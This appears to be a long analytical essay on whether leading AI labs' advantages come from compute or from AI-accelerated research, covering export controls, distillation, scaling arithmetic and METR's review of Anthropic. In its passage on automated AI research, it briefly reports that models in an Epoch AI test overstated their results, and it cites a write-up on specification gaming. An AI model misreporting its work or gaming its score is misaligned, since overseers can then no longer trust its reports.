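The effect of compute also looks smaller among large models. In the half of the major developers' models that used the most compute, β is 0.467 instead of 0.789. At that rate, the increase in compute from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 would add about 1.7, roughly two thirds of the total rise. Compute would still be the largest single contributor, but "80 to 90%" would be too high. This estimate is also rough because it comes from only 61 models.

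A lab that makes a good model also attracts investors and can buy more chips for the next one, so some of the effect that the regression attributes to compute may come from whatever made the lab successful. The developer terms correct for this only where a company's advantage stayed constant.

Finally, the study can't show whether proprietary techniques give the frontier labs much of an advantage. Its best estimates are that OpenAI uses compute about ten times as efficiently as small developers and Anthropic about nine times, but the margins of error are so wide that neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from no advantage.

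### What a developer effect may hide

The developer term, or "secret sauce", covers anything a company does consistently, not only clever private methods. Mertens and colleagues list good datasets and teacher models among the possibilities. A company that regularly trains on the outputs of a stronger model will look very efficient, because the calculation counts the student's compute but not the teacher's.

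Minitron 4B, the small model in the table above, is a clear case. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) describes how Nvidia's researchers made it by removing parts of a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining the rest on 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. Six times 4 billion parameters times 94 billion tokens is about 2.3 × 10^21, which matches the compute the study gives for Minitron. That figure leaves out the far larger amount of compute used to train the original model. Microsoft's high factor may have a similar explanation, since its small Phi models were trained partly on text generated by OpenAI's models.

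Better data can have the same effect without any teacher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, looks at nanochat, a small public project that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 at about a 600th of the training cost. The post roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to fuller use of the chips and 8 to better data. Its author says he or she has no experience training language models, and the numbers are guesses that multiply to 600. Still, it is plausible that choosing educational text over pages linked on Reddit made a large difference.

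How a follower saves compute matters for the compute view. A new algorithm could in principle let it overtake the leader, but distillation only helps it catch up and still depends on someone having paid to train the teacher model.

### The gap in compute and money

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) combined, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI had an even bigger advantage. Labs use most of their compute for experiments, so a lab with a tenth of the compute tests fewer ideas and also trains smaller models. Epoch AI doubts that copying and distillation can fully make up for a gap that large.

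Some arithmetic shows how far behind a tenfold gap should put a follower. Suppose both labs know the same methods and increase their compute at the same rate. If the compute in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold, both common estimates from past data, effective compute grows 14-fold a year. The leader had the follower's present effective compute

log 10 / log 14 ≈ 0.87 years

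ago, or about ten months. With Epoch AI's higher guess for algorithms, tenfold a year, the answer is about seven months. Estimates of the Chinese lag are mostly a little shorter than this, as one would expect if the followers recover part of the gap by distillation, but the fit is loose because a tenfold gap in spending needn't mean a tenfold gap in each training run.

By the same arithmetic, the lag stays constant if the ratio does. It grows if the ratio grows, or if progress slows for everyone, because each tenfold step then takes longer. In April 2026 Epoch AI guessed that the overall gap between American and Chinese labs hadn't changed much, but saw reasons it might widen, including the huge American data centres then under construction.

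The technology analyst Benedict Evans makes a similar argument about money. Nolan (2025) reported in *Leading AI labs have no ‘moat’ except access to capital* that Evans told a London conference that capital was the leading labs' only moat. The four biggest cloud companies had spent more than $200 billion on infrastructure the year before and expected to pass $300 billion that year. Evans thought the leaders were still vulnerable because models were becoming interchangeable commodities and anyone with enough money could build a competitive one. His example was DeepSeek, at a cost of around $1.6 billion.

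The cost of computing power keeps out universities and small companies, but it does little to stop Google or a government, and may even favour them over the specialist labs. Evans, in *How will OpenAI compete?*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have to compete in an extremely capital-intensive industry without cash from older businesses. Chinese companies have a different problem because the United States limits the chips they may buy.

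### The American chip rule of November 2026

Nvidia has needed a US licence to ship its H100, a leading AI chip of its day, to China since 2022, but Chinese companies found they could rent such chips abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts, and data centres there sold computing time to customers in China. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the licensing rules for exporting certain chips to China, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case decisions.

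On 19 November the same bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department, closed much of the rental route. Its new rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world that use chips subject to American export law. Under the main test, as described in the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a licence is required if a data centre gives a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. Data centres that share work count together, so a developer can't avoid the limit by splitting one training run among them. The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with some exceptions.

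The threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, a typical rate, that many chips would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 calculations in 90 days, a little over half of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025. Chinese developers can therefore still rent enough chips without a licence for experiments and small models, but not for the kind of flagship model they now make.

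The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau previously told companies that its regulations did not cover the sale of computing capacity as a service, and asked Congress for the power to control such sales. Data centres already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

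Moonshot seems to be the most exposed. It rents the chips it trains on and prefers overseas suppliers, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Its major releases have come about six months apart, but internally it expects gaps of 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. A person with knowledge of its operations thought its next flagship, Kimi K4, might slip to mid-2027. Moonshot has looked for more compute in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

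Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November, but one source now expects it in the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, the company has released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters. Z.ai says it performs as well as models three or four times its size.

These reports come from unnamed people and are mostly forecasts. They also mix the effects of the rule with those of OpenAI and Anthropic getting better at blocking distillation. The rule took effect only on the 19th, so it can hardly explain why GLM-5.5 missed its November date, and one source blamed the delay partly on the blocking. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution separates the two effects in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expects less distillation to slow the smaller updates between flagships, which depend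 on post-training, and less rented compute to hold back the large pretraining runs that flagships need.

Chinese chips are the obvious substitute, and DeepSeek and Z.ai have both worked with Huawei. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, while Tom's Hardware puts Nvidia's Rubin at 35 to 50 quadrillion. Huawei could compensate by supplying more chips, if it could produce enough. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom VOA also interviewed, says China still struggles to supply enough capacity for training, and that 2027 will be a critical year for showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long runs.

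### The argument from diminishing returns

Even a growing advantage in compute may buy less and less. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models trained on small budgets will eventually perform almost as well as the most expensive ones. (Thompson is also one of the three researchers behind the study of 809 models.)

Their argument starts from loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. When developers balance the size of the model and the amount of data well, loss falls with effective compute, C, roughly like this:

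loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

No amount of compute removes the 1.7. Because the exponent is small, the rest shrinks slowly as compute grows. Ten times the compute removes only about 30% of it, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute.

Now suppose that two developers each have $1,000 to train a model, which buys about 10^20 calculations. One spends $1,000 every year. The other multiplies its budget by 3.57 each year, the historical rate for the largest models. Both benefit from hardware that gets 1.4 times better a year and algorithms that get 2.8 times better. The formula then gives these results:

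| Year | Larger budget | Ratio of budgets | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 3.6 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 45 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 340,000 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 195 million | 0.03 |

The difference peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the ratio of budgets keeps growing. The big spender has less and less loss left to remove, while shared progress lowers the small spender's loss along the same curve. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson conclude that money alone may not preserve a large advantage in the long run.

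The weakness of the argument is that it relies on loss, which is not what people buy a model for. The three acknowledge that a tiny improvement in average loss can come with a large gain in ability. Learning arithmetic, for instance, improves the prediction of very few words in ordinary text. They are also unsure that their model applies when AI systems learn by trial and error instead of imitating human writing, as frontier models increasingly do. Their data are mixed. Models that are cheap to run had come much closer to the best, but among models of a fixed size, a rough stand-in for a fixed training budget, the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

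*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, narrows the claim considerably. It proves that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, provided that the follower's effective compute also keeps growing exponentially. The gap usually lasts on measures without a limit, and both kinds of measure can describe the same models.

Suppose a model fails a task if it gets any step wrong. With an error rate of 1% per step, it has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. With an error rate of 0.1%, that length rises to about 690 steps, and with 0.01%, to about 6,900. The last two models have nearly the same accuracy per step, 99.9% and 99.99%, but one can do tasks ten times as long as the other.

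Which measure matters depends on the use. An ordinary smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a more powerful computer is no help to someone who only wants to beat people, but it may help a great deal with running an AI agent on a month-long software project. Fogelson and colleagues draw the same distinction for export controls, which would only delay a rival where performance has a ceiling but could keep it behind where there is no ceiling. They also warn that a gap that eventually closes can grow for years first. Where customers want only the best model, even a very small lead can win all the business.

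Diminishing returns are therefore a good reason to expect today's frontier abilities to become cheap and widespread, but a much weaker reason to expect followers to catch up with the leaders, who will have moved on to harder tasks.

### Improvements that work best at large scale

The argument from diminishing returns assumes that better algorithms help large and small developers equally, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that they don't.

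An earlier study estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out where the gain came from by building small models and removing the improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements raised efficiency less than twofold. Together, the ones they tested were equivalent to using 7.9 times the compute, well below the 21.7 times they got by multiplying the separate effects. Even with generous allowances for improvements they didn't test, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

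They then trained models of different sizes and watched how the gains changed. Most stayed about the same, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, from 7.9 times to 29 times within the range they tested. They extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 calculations, their figure for training budgets in 2023, and estimated these gains:

- 352 times from replacing LSTMs with early transformers
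- 3.7 times from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data, which DeepMind worked out in 2022
- 2.6 times from everything else

Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,400 times. Measured logarithmically, the improvements that grow with scale make up 88% of that total. At 10^16 calculations, the total gain was only about 20 times, less than hardware improved over ten years.

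A rich lab gains more from such improvements and may also find them more easily. An improvement that looks modest in a small test may turn out to be important in a large one, and a group that can only afford small tests might drop it.

However, the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so reaching 2023 budgets requires extrapolating by a factor of roughly 100,000. The researchers also left out data quality and everything after 2023. The earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), considered gains that grow with scale and judged them negligible, but it relied on published results from many different models, which makes such an effect hard to detect.

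The finding is also less relevant to the present race than it may seem, because every leading lab already uses transformers and knows how to balance parameters against data. These two improvements made extra compute more valuable than it was in 2012, but they don't give the leader a further advantage over a follower that uses them too. A further advantage would require a new method that also makes extra compute more valuable. Mertens and colleagues, whose data begin in late 2022, looked for a change in the value of compute over time and found a small rise that could easily be due to chance.

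*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a simple model of how such methods would work:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the available algorithms and T is training compute. If A rises from 10 to 100, a lab with T = 100 goes from 1,000 to 10,000, while a lab with T = 10 stays at 100. The smaller lab has the same algorithms but too little compute to benefit from them. The paper also suggests a different explanation for the history. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because their employers were scaling up and wanted them. If that is right, Chinese labs that are short of chips might find more improvements that work well at small scale, because they have more reason to look for them.

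### What would refute the compute view

The clearest refutation of this view would be a lab that reached the frontier with about a tenth of its rivals' compute and stayed there for several releases. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that DeepSeek trained R1 with a tenth of the compute behind OpenAI's o1, although the figure for o1 is little more than a guess. R1 isn't enough to refute the view, because it matched the best American model only briefly. A fair count of a lab's compute would include failed experiments and, if the lab had used distillation, the teacher model's compute. The tests would have to be new and varied, because a distilled model can do better on familiar benchmarks than in general use.

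Better data could also undermine the view. If the large labs disclosed their training compute, researchers could repeat the study of 809 models on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. If compute explained, say, a third of the differences at the frontier, something else would have to explain most of the lead.

The November chip rule may provide a test sooner. Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. If compute decides the order, those two should lose ground during 2027 to DeepSeek and Z.ai, which have gone further in adapting to Chinese chips. The campaign against distillation affects all four, so it should distort a comparison among them less than a comparison with American labs. The test works only if the rule reduces Moonshot's compute, which it won't if the bureau grants licences freely or Moonshot finds enough chips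 elsewhere. But if Moonshot loses most of its overseas chips and still releases Kimi K4 on its old six-month schedule, no further behind the frontier than K3 was, that will be strong evidence against the compute view.

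## The view that a lead can feed on itself

Some people expect the leading lab to pull further ahead through research feedback, which means using AI systems to speed up the research that produces the next ones. The lab with the best model gets the most help, so it improves fastest, and its next model helps it even more. If this effect is strong enough, a lead of a few months could grow until no rival can close it.

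A lead can feed on itself only if AI speeds up the leader's research more than its rivals'. There is much less evidence for this than for AI speeding up AI research in general.

### From Good to *AI 2027*

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the basic idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat people at every intellectual activity would beat them at designing machines. It could then design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. But he was comparing machines with people, so he had little reason to consider what would happen to the second-best laboratory.

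Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to competition in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected labs to run huge numbers of automated researchers and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He thought a lead of months could be decisive at that speed, so he urged American labs to guard their secrets much more closely.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quantifies the process. In early 2026, its fictional American company, OpenBrain, improves its algorithms 50% faster than it would without AI, and so faster than its competitors. Its advantage grows with each model. A Chinese rival has too few chips to keep up and steals the weights of one of OpenBrain's models.

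Companies now describe a similar feedback loop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a January 2026 passage that Lockwood quotes that the loop might be only one or two years from the point where AI builds its successor on its own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers already ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025.

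### When progress speeds itself up

Better AI researchers don't guarantee that progress will keep speeding up, because the easy improvements run out. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, consider a case where AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the lab can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Whether progress speeds up depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

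Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. The next ones would take this long:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 | 24 | 48 |

Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. When r is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes four times as much effort as the one before, but the lab has only twice as many AI researchers, so the work takes twice as long. When r is 2, each doubling takes only 1.4 times as much effort as the one before, so twice as many researchers finish it sooner.

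Eth and Davidson concluded from past efficiency gains that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. But Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that most of the measured gains from 2012 to 2023 came from methods that work better at larger scale. A lab with a fixed supply of chips wouldn't get the part of those gains that depends on growing scale, so estimates of r based on the historical record may be too high.

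Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

With ten times the labour and the same chips, progress is about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55). If "effort" means labour and compute combined in this way, doubling the labour alone raises effort only 1.46-fold, so r has to exceed about 1.8, instead of 1, for progress to accelerate.

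AI researchers might partly overcome this limit by choosing experiments more carefully or finding bugs before a run begins. More efficient software also reduces the compute each small experiment needs. But a lab with few chips still couldn't test methods whose benefits appear only in large models.

### What feedback does to a lag

Suppose two labs have each been gaining 1 unit a month on some index, and the leader is 4 units ahead. The leader then starts using a new internal model in its research and gains 2 units a month, while the follower still gains 1.

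After 12 months the leader is at 28 and the follower at 12. The leader passed 12 in month 4, so the lag is 8 months. The follower needs another 16 units to reach 28, so the forward gap is 16 months.

If the follower copies half of the leader's extra speed, perhaps by buying access to a similar model or learning how the leader uses its own, it gains 1.5 units a month and reaches 18 units by month 12.

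| | Leader | Follower | Lag (months) | Forward gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, before either lab speeds up | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Month 4, no copying | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Month 12, no copying | 28 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| Month 12, half the extra speed copied | 28 | 18 | 5 | 6.7 |

A follower that copies half the leader's extra speed avoids most of the increase in its lag. The leader still pulls away by half a unit a month, but after a year the lag is only one month longer than at the start.

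The month 4 row shows why a lag is a poor early warning. The distance between the labs and the forward gap have both doubled, but the lag is still four months because the follower has only just reached the point where the leader began to speed up.

Both examples assume that the leader is faster. Suppose instead that a lab's speed depends only on how good its own models are. It gains 1 unit a month up to level 10, then 2 a month up to level 30, and 4 a month after that. If the labs again start at 4 and 0, after 18 months the leader is at 38 and the follower at 26. The distance has tripled from 4 units to 12. But the leader reached 26 in month 14, so the follower is still four months behind, and it will stay four months behind because it goes through the same stages at the same speeds.

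Research feedback can therefore make a lag matter more without making it longer. The lag grows only if the leader gains more speed at a given level of capability than the follower does when it reaches that level. The leader might, for example, have more chips to run its AI researchers on, or be better at organising those researchers.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up a frontier lab is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI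 use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

On METR's main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

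The estimate depends a good deal on method, and other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that the index might have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

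Outsiders can't check most of the case. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that describing exactly what was driving the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", and he called the information commercially sensitive. Anthropic evidently thinks that rivals don't yet know everything it has learned and could use it if they did. This fits the view that private know-how matters, but it also suggests that a leak could shrink the lead.

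METR's study provides strong evidence that Anthropic has sped up but little evidence about whether its lead is growing, because it compares the company with its own past. If OpenAI and Google have also doubled their speed, none of the three has gained on the others.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had contributed in late 2025.

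Tadepalli argues that this leaves out the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to give them more chips, because otherwise they would have more ideas than they can test. When he accounts for the extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. In Greenblatt's formula, four times the R&D compute makes software progress almost 1.9 times as fast even if labour stays the same.

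Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. This doesn't show that compute caused the acceleration, because Anthropic was adding chips before it too, and only growth above the earlier trend can explain a change in speed. The share of spending that goes to experiments also isn't public. If Tadepalli is right, much of what looks like a lead feeding on itself comes from having more chips, which a rival with enough money could also buy.

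Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the other end and asks how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled overall progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Her argument runs as follows:

1. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress. She puts the figure at two to three times. (With the growth rates used earlier, fivefold a year for compute and Epoch AI's tenfold for algorithms, it comes to about 2.7.)
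2. Algorithms improve through both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the chips for experiments don't increase faster, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After months of this, labour has to be higher still, perhaps ten times what it would be without AI.

Her tenfold estimate is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal polls on Slack, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the whole company's.

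Earlier surveys gave lower figures. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic employees reported a median fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic thought the true gain was a bit lower. The best guess in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is that a real fourfold gain would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast.

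The eightfold rise in code is also hard to interpret, and Anthropic concedes that it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July, METR (2026) described two possible explanations. AI may have made coding at least 23 times as fast, and engineers then spent most of their time on other work because extra code wasn't worth much. Or AI may have sped up coding far less but made extra code worth writing. METR concluded that researchers as a whole were plausibly getting more than twice as much done.

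### Can AI do the research itself?

Most of the help still comes from people using AI as an assistant. METR reported that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon. The condition r > 1 assumes that AI has replaced the researchers, but as long as people still choose the experiments and interpret the results, their time limits the speed-up.

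OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes the company's aim of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, looked at research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI estimates that agents finished 46% of these tasks without help when staff assigned them in October, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

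Doubling the success rate in seven months is fast, though some of the rise may come from staff learning which tasks to hand over. OpenAI, like Anthropic, is speeding up its work with AI. Its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A university group could buy access to a similar model, but probably couldn't afford to use it on that scale.

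Finding a new method is a harder test than finishing a short task. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI gave models thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as one people had recently found, which the models hadn't seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 only 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

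Other tests had more favourable results. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that collects ideas from language models, writes the code and tests them on many chips at once. It found a post-training method that scored 69.4%, against 48.0% for GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier quickly. Claude Fable introduced new ideas, while the older models Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly just shortened the training schedule of an existing solution by Keller Jordan, the inventor of Muon.

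These tasks are easier for AI than most research because they are small and have a single score to improve. Beating a standard method is also easier than matching the best that people have found, which may explain much of the difference from Epoch AI's result. AI has not completely taken over ordinary work either. In November Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

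### Models that only the lab can use

A lab can use a model in its own research before anyone else has access. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Suppose a new model makes research twice as fast. In six weeks of exclusive use, the lab makes twelve weeks' progress at the old speed, gaining six weeks on a rival that still has the old tools. If the lab then releases the model, the rival can work as fast, but the lab keeps its gain and may already have something better.

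Anthropic has several such models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased ones, known in METR's report as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. They finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

Unreleased models also affect what outsiders can see. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in its technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace had otherwise stayed the same. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) The internal models make the single-jump argument hard to maintain.

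Exclusive use of its unreleased models gives Anthropic a smaller advantage over OpenAI and Google, which have their own, than over followers that have to wait for the leaders to release one.

### What could stop a lead from compounding

A follower needn't match the leader's best model to benefit from AI in its research. Most of the speed-up comes from models good enough to write code and run experiments, and developers can buy access to very capable ones or download them. The groups that ran the small tests above used such models to look for training methods. But they lack compute, both for experiments and for running thousands of AI agents.

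The gains from automating any one kind of work also run out. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* describes progress as a series of overlapping S-shaped curves, one for each type of work that AI learns to do. Progress jumps when models can take over a type of work, then levels off once they have. If coding took up half of a researcher's time, even instant coding would only double their output. For the acceleration to continue, AI has to take over the other half as well. A large jump in 2026 is consistent with either the start of runaway feedback or a single large gain from automating code.

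METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

Chips could be the limit that lasts longest. The formula in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a small lab no benefit from algorithms too advanced for its compute. It also implies that automated researchers would soon stop helping a lab that couldn't buy more chips. A leader may escape that limit by earning more. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that higher revenue pays for more compute, which keeps the cycle going. He found that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Epoch AI finds a smaller difference in compute spending, which is growing fourfold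 a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

That comparison is also evidence against the idea that an early lead is safe. OpenAI was well ahead when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and it had more money and users than Anthropic. Both Anthropic and Google still caught up. People who think a lead compounds can reply that AI was doing very little research in 2023, so the feedback hadn't begun.

### Leaders that choose to slow down

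A leader may also decide not to use its full advantage. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules a few days before Amodei made his call.

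Amodei announced specific measures on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

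Delaying pretraining gives rivals time to catch up. The 14-day wait slows research feedback directly, because researchers have to keep using the older model for two more weeks. Anthropic finished training its last three internal models only a month or two apart, so if it applied the wait to every such model, two weeks would be a large part of the time before the next one. But the pause on releases may help Anthropic stay ahead, because its staff can still use the new models after the wait, while rivals can neither use them nor train on their answers.

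In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a median estimate that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the postponed model can start from better methods, and other labs haven't stopped. The estimate covers when dangerous capabilities will arrive, not which lab will be ahead, so the delay could still reduce Anthropic's lead if OpenAI and Google carry on at full speed.

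A voluntary slowdown therefore does little to limit compounding unless the leader keeps it up for much longer. It may also be hardest to keep up when feedback is strongest, because the leader then gives up more progress with each week of waiting.

### Measurements that would show compounding

The clearest sign that a lead is feeding on itself would be a forward gap that keeps growing over several generations of models, when all the labs' models, including unreleased ones, are tested on the same tasks. The lag should start to grow later, as in the example. Public rankings might not show either change if the leader releases its models more slowly than its rivals.

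METR measured one rise in speed, to about twice the old rate, and a single gain from automating code could explain it. A second rise, to three or four times the old rate by late 2027 without a matching increase in experiment compute, would be much better evidence of feedback. Checking this would require companies to disclose how much compute they use for experiments, the figure missing from the disagreement between METR and Tadepalli.

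Outsiders could compare the tools by giving the leader's internal model and the best public model the same unsolved research problem and the same budget. Prime Intellect has run a public test that could serve as a template, in which its agents try to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance in as few steps as possible. The agents start from a method that needs 3,290 steps and are told only that a better one exists. The latest claimed record is 2,600. If internal models consistently found much larger improvements than public ones, the leader would have a research advantage that its rivals couldn't buy.

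Anthropic could also use its 14-day wait to measure the effect. Using the same number of chips, it could compare how quickly its researchers improve training efficiency just before and just after they get each new model. If each model brought a larger gain than the last, research feedback would be getting stronger. If the gains shrank, Anthropic's speed would probably level off, and followers using slightly older models would lose less by waiting.

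## How far ahead the leading labs are

In late 2026, most estimates put the best open-weight and Chinese models between three and ten months behind the best closed American ones. The range is wide because people use different tests and compare different groups of models. First place on Epoch AI's index changed hands nine times between March 2023 and September 2026, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

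### How to work out a lag

Raschka measures lags on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. He takes the day a model's weights came out and looks back to the first day on which a public closed model had scored at least as high. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the steps are:

1. The model scores 337.
2. The first closed model to score 337 or more was Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September 2026.
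3. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days.
4. By 3 December no open-weight model had scored higher, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

Closed models improve in jumps, one release at a time, so a tiny difference in score can change a lag by months. The same rule gives very different results with the scores that Epoch AI had in its Capabilities Index on 1 September:

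| Open-weight model | Released | Lag on the Progress Index | Lag on Epoch AI's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days | 33 days |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 130 days | 34 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days | 133 days |

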